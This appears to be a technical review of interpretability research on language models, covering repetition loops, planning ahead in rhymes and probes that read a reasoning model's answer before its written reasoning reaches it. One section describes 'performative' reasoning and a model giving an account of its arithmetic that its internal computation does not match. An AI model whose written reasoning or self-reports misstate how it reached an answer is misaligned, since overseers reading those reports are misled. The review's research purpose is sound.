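Weakening the heads probably harmed useful copying much more than the perplexity suggests, because ordinary prose needs little long-range copying and its perplexity would hardly change if that copying got worse. The paper's text reports that the weakened model accurately followed requests for up to 512 copies, but its comparison of scaling methods gives only 118.9 copies when 512 were requested. The weakening also depends only on the length of the answer, so with natural logarithms the heads are down to about 22% of their normal strength by the hundredth token, even if nothing has been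 repeated.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens after the loop began with the average over the 30 tokens before:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

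The neurons with the largest increases were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the top four became more active as the repetition continued.

A neuron that becomes much more active during repetition doesn't necessarily promote it. For example, an entropy neuron in GPT-2 is more active in repeated text, but it restrains the model's confidence. To test for a causal effect, Hiraoka and Inui set the neurons with the largest increases to zero from the start of the loop. Up to 25% of the looping texts stopped looping, or 35% with the best settings. Zeroing random neurons had a smaller effect. They conclude that the neurons they identified account for roughly 30% of the problem and leave open what causes the rest.

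In the reverse experiment, adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations made many texts that had not looped begin to repeat. Doing the same to random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. In one text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence, then began copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons trigger copying rather than make particular words more likely.

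The same copying is useful when a prompt contains examples to follow. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* measured the effect of ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained ten labelled examples, and the model had to label a new input as patterned, such as "XHXH", or not. The table shows how much ablation reduced the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly.

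| Ablated components | Three tasks with letters | Two tasks with word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | 75–77 points | 53–63 points |
| 250 repetition neurons, late layers | 43–68 points | 38–59 points |
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | 2–7 points | 2–5 points |

Ablating the late-layer neurons reduced repetitive output by up to 40%. Ablating the top 3% of attention heads also reduced it sharply, but repetition increased again when the researchers removed more heads. Both ablations badly damage the model's ability to learn from examples, so neither is a good remedy. The middle-layer neurons are a better target, because ablating them also reduced repetition and the model kept most of that ability. On translation, ablating the late-layer neurons lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 4 to 12 points, while ablating the middle-layer neurons lowered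 it by less than 1 point.

### Loops in reasoning models

Larger models and better training data made looping less common in ordinary chatbots, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

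All nine models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. With greedy choice, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. A model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

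One of OpenThinker's failures supports this. The model had to count ways of pairing letters into words. It kept rederiving, in different phrasings, that each word was a sorted pair, and then got stuck repeating one statement. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text up to just before the final loop, it made substantial progress, also with greedy decoding, so the text alone did not force a loop.

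To explain how learning errors cause loops, they consider a step at which the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to imitate. Moving forward means picking the right one of $n$ options, and the student can't tell them apart. The student's average loss is then lowest if it assigns

$$P(\text{go back}) = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{each way forward}) = \frac{0.7}{n}$$

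With five options, each way forward has a probability of only 0.14, so a model that chooses greedily goes back every time, even though the teacher would usually have gone forward.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a puzzle in which one of five paths from a junction leads to the goal. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while a random guess would succeed in 20%. They trained another version on walks that sometimes included a wrong path. At a temperature of 1, it succeeded in about 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature keeps the model from always going back, but it doesn't help the model learn which path is right.

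Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In a second version of the puzzle, the training walks chose among the five paths at random, so each should have had a probability of 0.2. The trained model slightly favoured some paths, and mostly the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy choice, it therefore kept taking those paths and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. In this version, every positive temperature tested raised success to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's.

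Self-reinforcement can make a loop harder to leave, though it wasn't necessary for either kind of loop. In the first puzzle, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant as the model looped. When the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training examples with endless loops, that probability rose towards 1. Real training data contains repetition too. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that looping correlated strongly with repetition in the training data. They greatly reduced looping by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training.

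For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Loops of digits were common in every kind of open model. Loops of whole statements occurred in 4% to 45% of answers from open reasoning models, but in under 3% of those from base and chat models. Closed models from 2025 looped less, and Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode had a total loop rate of 4.7%. Some loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.

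In loops of statements, the reasoning began to repeat before the wording did. Duan and colleagues clustered sentences by their average final-layer state and found that the model began cycling through the same clusters while the wording still varied. At this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and later occurrences of these words attended more to earlier ones. Once the text began to repeat exactly, entropy dropped towards zero. The researchers conclude that this attention pattern drives the loop, but they observed it without intervening, so the pattern could instead result from the model repeatedly starting over.

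### One mechanism or several?

The head and neuron accounts could describe the same process at two levels, with induction heads detecting a repeat and then activating repetition neurons. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* argues for this because ablating both groups together lowered pattern recognition by more than 90% in three of five tasks, more than ablating either group alone. But two separate routes to the output would produce the same result. Hiraoka and Inui found that the layers with many repetition neurons partly matched those with many induction heads in Gemma-2B, but did not match them well in the Pythia and Llama models they tested.

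A more direct experiment would be to switch off the induction heads during a loop and check whether the repetition neurons become less active. Researchers could then restore those neurons' earlier activations while keeping the heads off. If the loop returned, the heads would be acting largely through the neurons.

Explanations based on training data are compatible with both accounts, because they address why a model acquires such components. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training determines whether induction heads form. It also notes that the causal experiments cover only a few models, because researchers have to train each one themselves.

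Studies disagree on whether all loops depend on the same heads. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had Pythia-1.4B produce identical loops from two kinds of prompt: ordinary text that led to a loop under greedy decoding, and text that already contained the repeated phrase twice. After ordinary text, the model was confident from the first cycle, and many heads each pushed slightly towards the loop. After the prompt with copies, its confidence started low, and a few heads produced most of the effect while others counteracted it.

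Two heads contributed in both cases, but after ordinary text they did not reach full strength until the output contained two copies. Induction-style copying may therefore sustain a loop that something else started. Mahaut and Franzon measured each head's contribution but did not ablate any heads, so this remains a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' evidence can't rule it out, because they studied models that had been told to repeat a word.

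Switching off induction heads at different times could show whether they start loops or only sustain them. If they start loops, switching them off before the first repeat should prevent most loops. If they only sustain loops, switching them off should make little difference until the text has begun to repeat. In a reasoning model, the best time to test this would be after the reasoning has started to repeat but before the wording has. If learning errors are the underlying cause, a model without its induction heads might stop repeating itself word for word but still keep returning to the same failed step.

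## How much is decided before it is written?

Duan and colleagues found that when reasoning models got stuck in loops of statements, their internal states began to cycle while the wording still varied. Text can therefore lag behind the computation that produces it. The same could happen in ordinary writing if a model's internal state in effect determines a later word, or the answer to a question, before the model writes it.

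### Reading several words ahead

The open model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the residual stream at a word like "in" already carries "York", the token after next. They trained linear readouts, similar to the tuned lens but aimed at later tokens. They also copied that residual stream state into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the run produced the original continuation. The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to draw out that continuation.

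With these learned vectors, a state from the middle of the network predicted the token after next correctly in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy was 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 0.3 and 95% when it was above 0.9. Multi-token names like "New York" don't explain the result, because accuracy on names was slightly lower, at 44%.

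These figures probably overstate how much a single state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. The run with the copied state also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". The layers above the copied state could also compute information the state did not yet contain. The linear readouts had neither advantage and were right about half as often.

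### Preparation without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if its representation of a later word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. It must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to it, which they call backward planning. Predicting a later word from the model's internal state is not enough to show planning. They give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, but counting needs no planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this would probably not meet the second condition, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

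States can also help with later words by accident. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a state helps with later words. With "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that does not help with the next token but will help later. With "breadcrumbs", it computes only what the next token needs, and later positions find the same information useful. In the tea sentence, for example, information that someone is pouring a drink helps to predict "into" and later helps to predict "cup".

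Wu and colleagues used a method they call myopic training to measure pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one position because it will help predict later tokens. Attention heads at position 10, for example, can read the state at position 4, so ordinary training adjusts the computation at position 4 to reduce the loss at position 10. Myopic training blocks that adjustment. The model can still read earlier states, but training shapes each state only for its own next token. If the myopic model performs worse than the ordinary one, the difference measures pre-caching.

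The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards advance work. Each position holds a random number, which the model usually has to repeat. In 1% of cases, it must instead output a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has computed each sine as the number arrived. The ordinary model's loss was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, close to the 1.26 from always answering zero. In language models the size of GPT-2, myopic training did little harm, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The harm was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B.

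Even pre-caching need not involve a plan. An induction head relies on an earlier head to record at "Dursley" that the previous token was "Mrs". Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, argue that without pre-caching, a model could learn such two-step mechanisms only incidentally. But the record helps the model predict "Dursley" whenever "Mrs" appears again, whatever the sentence.

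Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help. In a model trained on the board game Othello, pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped form representations of squares that didn't affect the next legal move.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence for both forward and backward planning comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they built an attribution graph, which maps how internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt:

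1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks using 30 million features. Like a sparse autoencoder, it keeps most features at zero on any given text. But it predicts what the blocks will output, instead of rebuilding an activation from itself.
2. For this prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the imitation got wrong and copied the attention weights from the real model.
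3. Starting from "rabbit", they worked backwards and calculated how much each feature directly contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They removed the weak contributions and grouped related features by hand.

In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. These features later helped raise the score of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

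The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the real model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the newline. The model also planned backward from the final word. When they suppressed "rabbit", it dropped the comparison with "like" from the middle of the line and wrote words that led to "habit" instead.

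They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The wording before it was sometimes forced. For example, after "There once was a bot named Claude", the "green" version described the bot as "helpful and green".

The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers have inserted, but not how often it writes towards a planned word without this intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the others or the model doesn't always plan. Because the method copies the attention weights, it also can't explain why a head attended where it did. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts the researchers tried.

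### Rhymes in open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over 85 lines ending in one rhyme, such as "pain", and over 85 ending in another, such as "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to a single token of a new poem. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this size.

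The result at the last word only weakly supports that conclusion. Changing the state at "pain" to resemble the state at "sick" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would respond to that too. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which each model had to fill in the last word of the second line without seeing the first line. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the second line does lead up to its rhyme. But the few words just before the rhyme may be enough to produce this result, as "in the" is enough to suggest "night".

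In Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism that needs little planning. When the second line is nearly complete, features that signal the end of a line make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Steering the rhyme features in the 14-billion-parameter model produced the intended new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. However, the words the steered model wrote before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, which by their definition makes this forward planning without backward planning.

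In a shorter-range example, the same model chose an article to fit the noun that would follow. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made the model more likely to write "an" than "a". Ablating such features reduced the probability of "an" where "an" was correct.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that probes can detect. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline. When they replaced that state with the one from a poem with a different rhyme, the output changed to the new rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the rhyme depended on the state at the last word before the newline in the early layers, and on the state at the newline from about layer 30.

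Five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui patched only the route through these heads, 57% of the couplets switched to the new rhyme, which was about 90% of the effect of patching the newline's whole state. No head had a measurable effect by itself. Similarly, removing one neuron from the "an" community barely changed the output.

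Attempts to find Haiku's planning mechanism in smaller models have mostly failed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Haiku plans, and switched between planning and improvising on similar coding problems. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but a July 2026 correction explained that the intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the newline.

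A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested the newline's influence under more favorable conditions by stopping the prompt there, so that the model had to write the whole line. Injecting a word's feature at the newline made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire state, at every layer, with one from a poem that was identical except for the word setting the rhyme.

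| Model | Change at the newline | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Patch the state at one layer | 63% at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Patch the state at one layer | Almost none |
| Gemma 2 2B | Patch the state at every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change |

Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Gemma2 9B responds to changes at the newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not. A negative result at the newline also doesn't rule out planning, because the model could store the rhyme at the last word of the first line and use it throughout the second.

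### When a reasoning model settles on its answer

A chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long, which leaves much more room for the text to lag behind. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at many points and used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose:

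- An attention probe reads the residual stream at one layer, over all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning early, starts the answer for the model and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the written reasoning. It names the option the model seems to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

In simplified form, the attention probe computes

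$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{j \le t} \beta_j x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and the weights $\beta_j$ add up to 1. The probe learns $W$ and a rule for weighting the tokens. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best probe was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all cut-off points. An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, was right 31.85% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.24%. The answer is therefore not readable at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that carry it.

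On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a chain of thought and the monitor's rises from 0.25 to 0.90, the gap is roughly 0.55, the difference between rises of 0.65 and 0.10. A gap near zero means that information about the answer appears in the text and in the internal state at the same rate.

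| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer can be read with high confidence. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The figures compare rates of improvement, so 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. The monitor was also instructed to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, which may explain part of the gap.

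How easy a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smaller versions also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor early in their reasoning, probably because they had more left to work out.

### Do changes of mind in the text reflect changes inside?

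A model that writes "Wait" or "Actually" appears to be revising its answer. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to label such steps as backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations. They separated the chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout from all the others, and compared the two groups. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 chains were in the high-confidence group.

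These steps occurred 0.020 times per paragraph in the steadily confident chains and 0.045 times in the others. This difference is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests in saying that the steps occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Backtracking by itself was rare in both groups, at 0.001 and 0.003 per paragraph. The steps are therefore a sign of uncertainty, but they also occur when the probe detects none.

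The timing of reconsiderations is even less reliable. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, some results suggested that the written change came before the internal one. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted as large.

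### What this means for reading the reasoning

On an easy question, a model's written reasoning can be accurate about the subject but mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start of this reasoning to the end. Boppana and colleagues suggest that such "performative" reasoning arises because training mainly rewards correct final answers, not brevity or early disclosure, which is a simpler explanation than deliberate pretence.

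However, a model can still change an answer that a probe reads with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 then identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 and switched to another option, and the probe's prediction changed too. Researchers have to edit or resample the written steps to find out which ones change an answer.

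Stopping the reasoning early is a practical way to measure how much of it the answer needed. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's answer. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At a 95% threshold on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Much of the text on easy questions therefore adds little to average accuracy, though it may still correct a few answers.

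A model can also reach a correct answer by one method and write a plausible explanation that describes another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed no such procedure. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. The model wrote its explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand is equally inaccurate.

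Models do not write down all of their reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing "Texas", but the attribution graph included features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", much as suppressing the "Texas" neurons had changed the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. The unwritten step therefore affected the answer, although Haiku also used a shortcut.

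## Which steps of a long chain of reasoning decide the answer?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a step before they can find out which written steps change an answer. Tracing single tokens back to heads and neurons doesn't scale to a long chain of thought. The chains studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens. Every token depends on all the earlier ones, so a chain of that length contains almost nine million pairs of tokens in which the first could have affected the second.

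Even a complete circuit for every token would not show which steps decide the answer. Most of these circuits would explain how the model finished a word or copied a number, and none would show whether a different token would have led to a different answer, because that depends on what the model would have written afterwards.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about how one step affects another: how the model's internal state at the first step affects its internal state at the second, how a step changes the range of things the model might go on to write, and how much a step raised the probability of what the model did write. Finding out whether a step decided the answer means answering the second question, which takes many samples.

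### Tokens with high entropy

If the next-token distribution is almost certain, the model would nearly always write the same token there. Decisive tokens are therefore more likely to be found where entropy is high. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B reason about AIME contest problems and measured the entropy at more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672 at only a fifth. (The tea example, at 0.714, would just make the top fifth.)

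The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The researchers call the top fifth by entropy "forking tokens", because the reasoning could go several ways from there.

To test this, they used one temperature for forking tokens and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

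Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. Lowering the temperature changes almost nothing at a token that is already near-certain, while raising it lets errors accumulate. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to 0.969, and the chance of writing 100 such tokens without an error falls from 90% to 4%. The harm from lowering the temperature at forking tokens is better evidence that the choices made there affect the answer.

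The researchers also trained Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In one version, only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed to the weight updates. The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on top fifth | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 37% |
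| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 24% |

Training on only the other four fifths worked much worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that forking tokens account for nearly all the gains from this kind of training. But a near-certain token usually contributes little to training, because the gradient of its log probability is close to zero. Leaving such tokens out should therefore make little difference to training, whether or not the answer depends on them. It is harder to explain why leaving them out helped the larger models, though the longer answers may account for some of the gain.

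### Does an uncertain token change the answer?

Several tokens can be likely at a position and all lead to the same answer. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which are those in phrases such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they collected short phrases from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

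The second figure is low partly because planning phrases are rare. If they made up 3% of the text, they could account for at most a tenth of the top 30%. The list of phrases is also deliberately incomplete. Even so, high entropy is clearly a poor sign of planning. An uncertain token in the middle of a calculation might also decide the answer, even though it isn't part of any planning.

Synonyms are another problem. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that entropy is high when "company" and "company's" are both likely, although the choice hardly matters. They therefore test each suspected fork by changing the token and letting the model continue. Their models, all trained from Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether two figures in company reports state the same fact. For each response, the test works as follows:

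1. Take the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of the three most likely alternatives in turn.
3. Sample ten continuations from each replacement and count how many end in a different answer from the original.
4. Call the position a fork if more than half do so for at least one alternative.

In one response, the model could have written "2023" instead of "2024" as the date of a figure, or "consistent" instead of "different" in its verdict. Both positions were forks, but the second is less informative because a word in the verdict is almost the answer itself.

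This test is a clear improvement on entropy alone, but it lacks a control in which the original token stays in place. If 40% of continuations gave the other answer whatever the token was, at least one of the three alternatives would pass the threshold by chance about 42% of the time. The test also misses any decisive token where the model was confident, because it covers only the five most uncertain positions.

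*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save computation by branching from a single partial answer. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A program then picks one position where the model's confidence is supposed to be lowest, samples 32 continuations from it and takes a majority vote. Across three models and three tests, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than writing 32 answers from the beginning. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 4.0.

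The token savings are weak evidence that the chosen token is special, because the continuations share everything before the fork, so branching at any late position would save tokens. On the 2024 AIME problems, 83% of the forks came right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, but that means little without the rate for random positions. In one comparison, a DeepSeek model scored 86.0% whether it branched at the position with the lowest confidence, the highest confidence or the highest entropy, or started all its answers from the beginning.

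The paper's formula for confidence adds to the doubt. The method averages $\ln p$ over the ten most likely tokens at each position and branches where this average is lowest. The average is lowest when the distribution is most peaked, because most of the ten tokens then have very low probabilities. If the code follows the formula, the method therefore branches where the model is most certain. This would also explain why its forks were so often symbols such as "=" and "+", since tokens in formulas usually have low entropy.

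### Resampling from each sentence

Sentences are more manageable units, and each often corresponds to one step of the reasoning. The average chain in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences, or about 10,300 pairs of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each of ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, they collected one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. About 33% were computations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked.

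One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the answer seems to be 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The correct chain went like this:

| Sentences | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | Five digits with four bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | It should check this, perhaps for a leading zero |
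| 13 | Alternatively, it could convert the number to decimal first |
| 14–33 | The number is 419,430 in decimal |
| 34–41 | This lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | That contradicts the earlier answer |
| 46–63 | Both calculations give the same results again |
| 64–73 | Leading zeros may explain the difference |

The researchers sampled 100 rollouts (complete continuations) at each sentence. The share that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. The doubts in sentences 9 and 12 therefore didn't raise this share by themselves.

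When the model resampled sentence 13, it sometimes took a different approach. The paper prints five of the replacements, and the two that led to the right answer proposed converting the whole number. One that led to a wrong answer began by noting that the first 6 is 0110 in binary, even though this fact explains why 20 is wrong.

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by forced answering, which ends the reasoning early and makes the model answer. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this, forcing 100 answers at each sentence. The method missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had proposed the conversion at that point but had not carried it out.

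Across all the chains, forced answers changed most after computations. A computation adds a result to the text, and the model can use that result immediately, while a plan adds no result and can help only if the model continues reasoning. Forced answers can show when an answer becomes available, as in the experiments where probes could read answers early, but they are poor evidence of what led the model to that answer.

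The researchers' own measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning both with and without the sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D\big(p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $A$ is the final answer, and $T_i$ is the sentence the model writes when it resamples from that point. The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. A small language model turns both sentences into vectors, and they count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.

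An invented example shows why this filter is necessary. Suppose that 80% of rollouts answer 19 when sentence 13 stays in place, and the rest answer 20. The model then resamples the sentence 100 times. Sixty of the replacements only reword it, and 48 of those rollouts answer 19. The other 40 replacements change its meaning, and only 10 of those rollouts answer 19. The filter keeps only these 40, so the comparison is between 25% and 80%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.70. Without the filter, all 100 rollouts would count, 58% of them would answer 19, and the divergence would be only 0.13.

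On average, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than computations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result on the same problems. This is probably because earlier sentences largely determine the computations. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will almost certainly multiply 6 by 65,536, even if someone removes the sentence where it first did so. In line with this, resampled computations differed in meaning from the original less often than resampled plans did.

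The measure has some weaknesses. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between originals and replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different whatever they contain. The estimate is very noisy if fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter. The researchers also picked problems that the model often gets right and often gets wrong. On a question that the model nearly always gets right, few sentences could make much difference to the answer.

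### When a removed step comes back

A model can leave out a sentence and then write much the same thing three sentences later. Counterfactual importance would then be low even if the answer depended on that idea. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stopped returning, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They also introduced a stricter measure that counts only rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later point:

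$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D\big(p(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\big)$$

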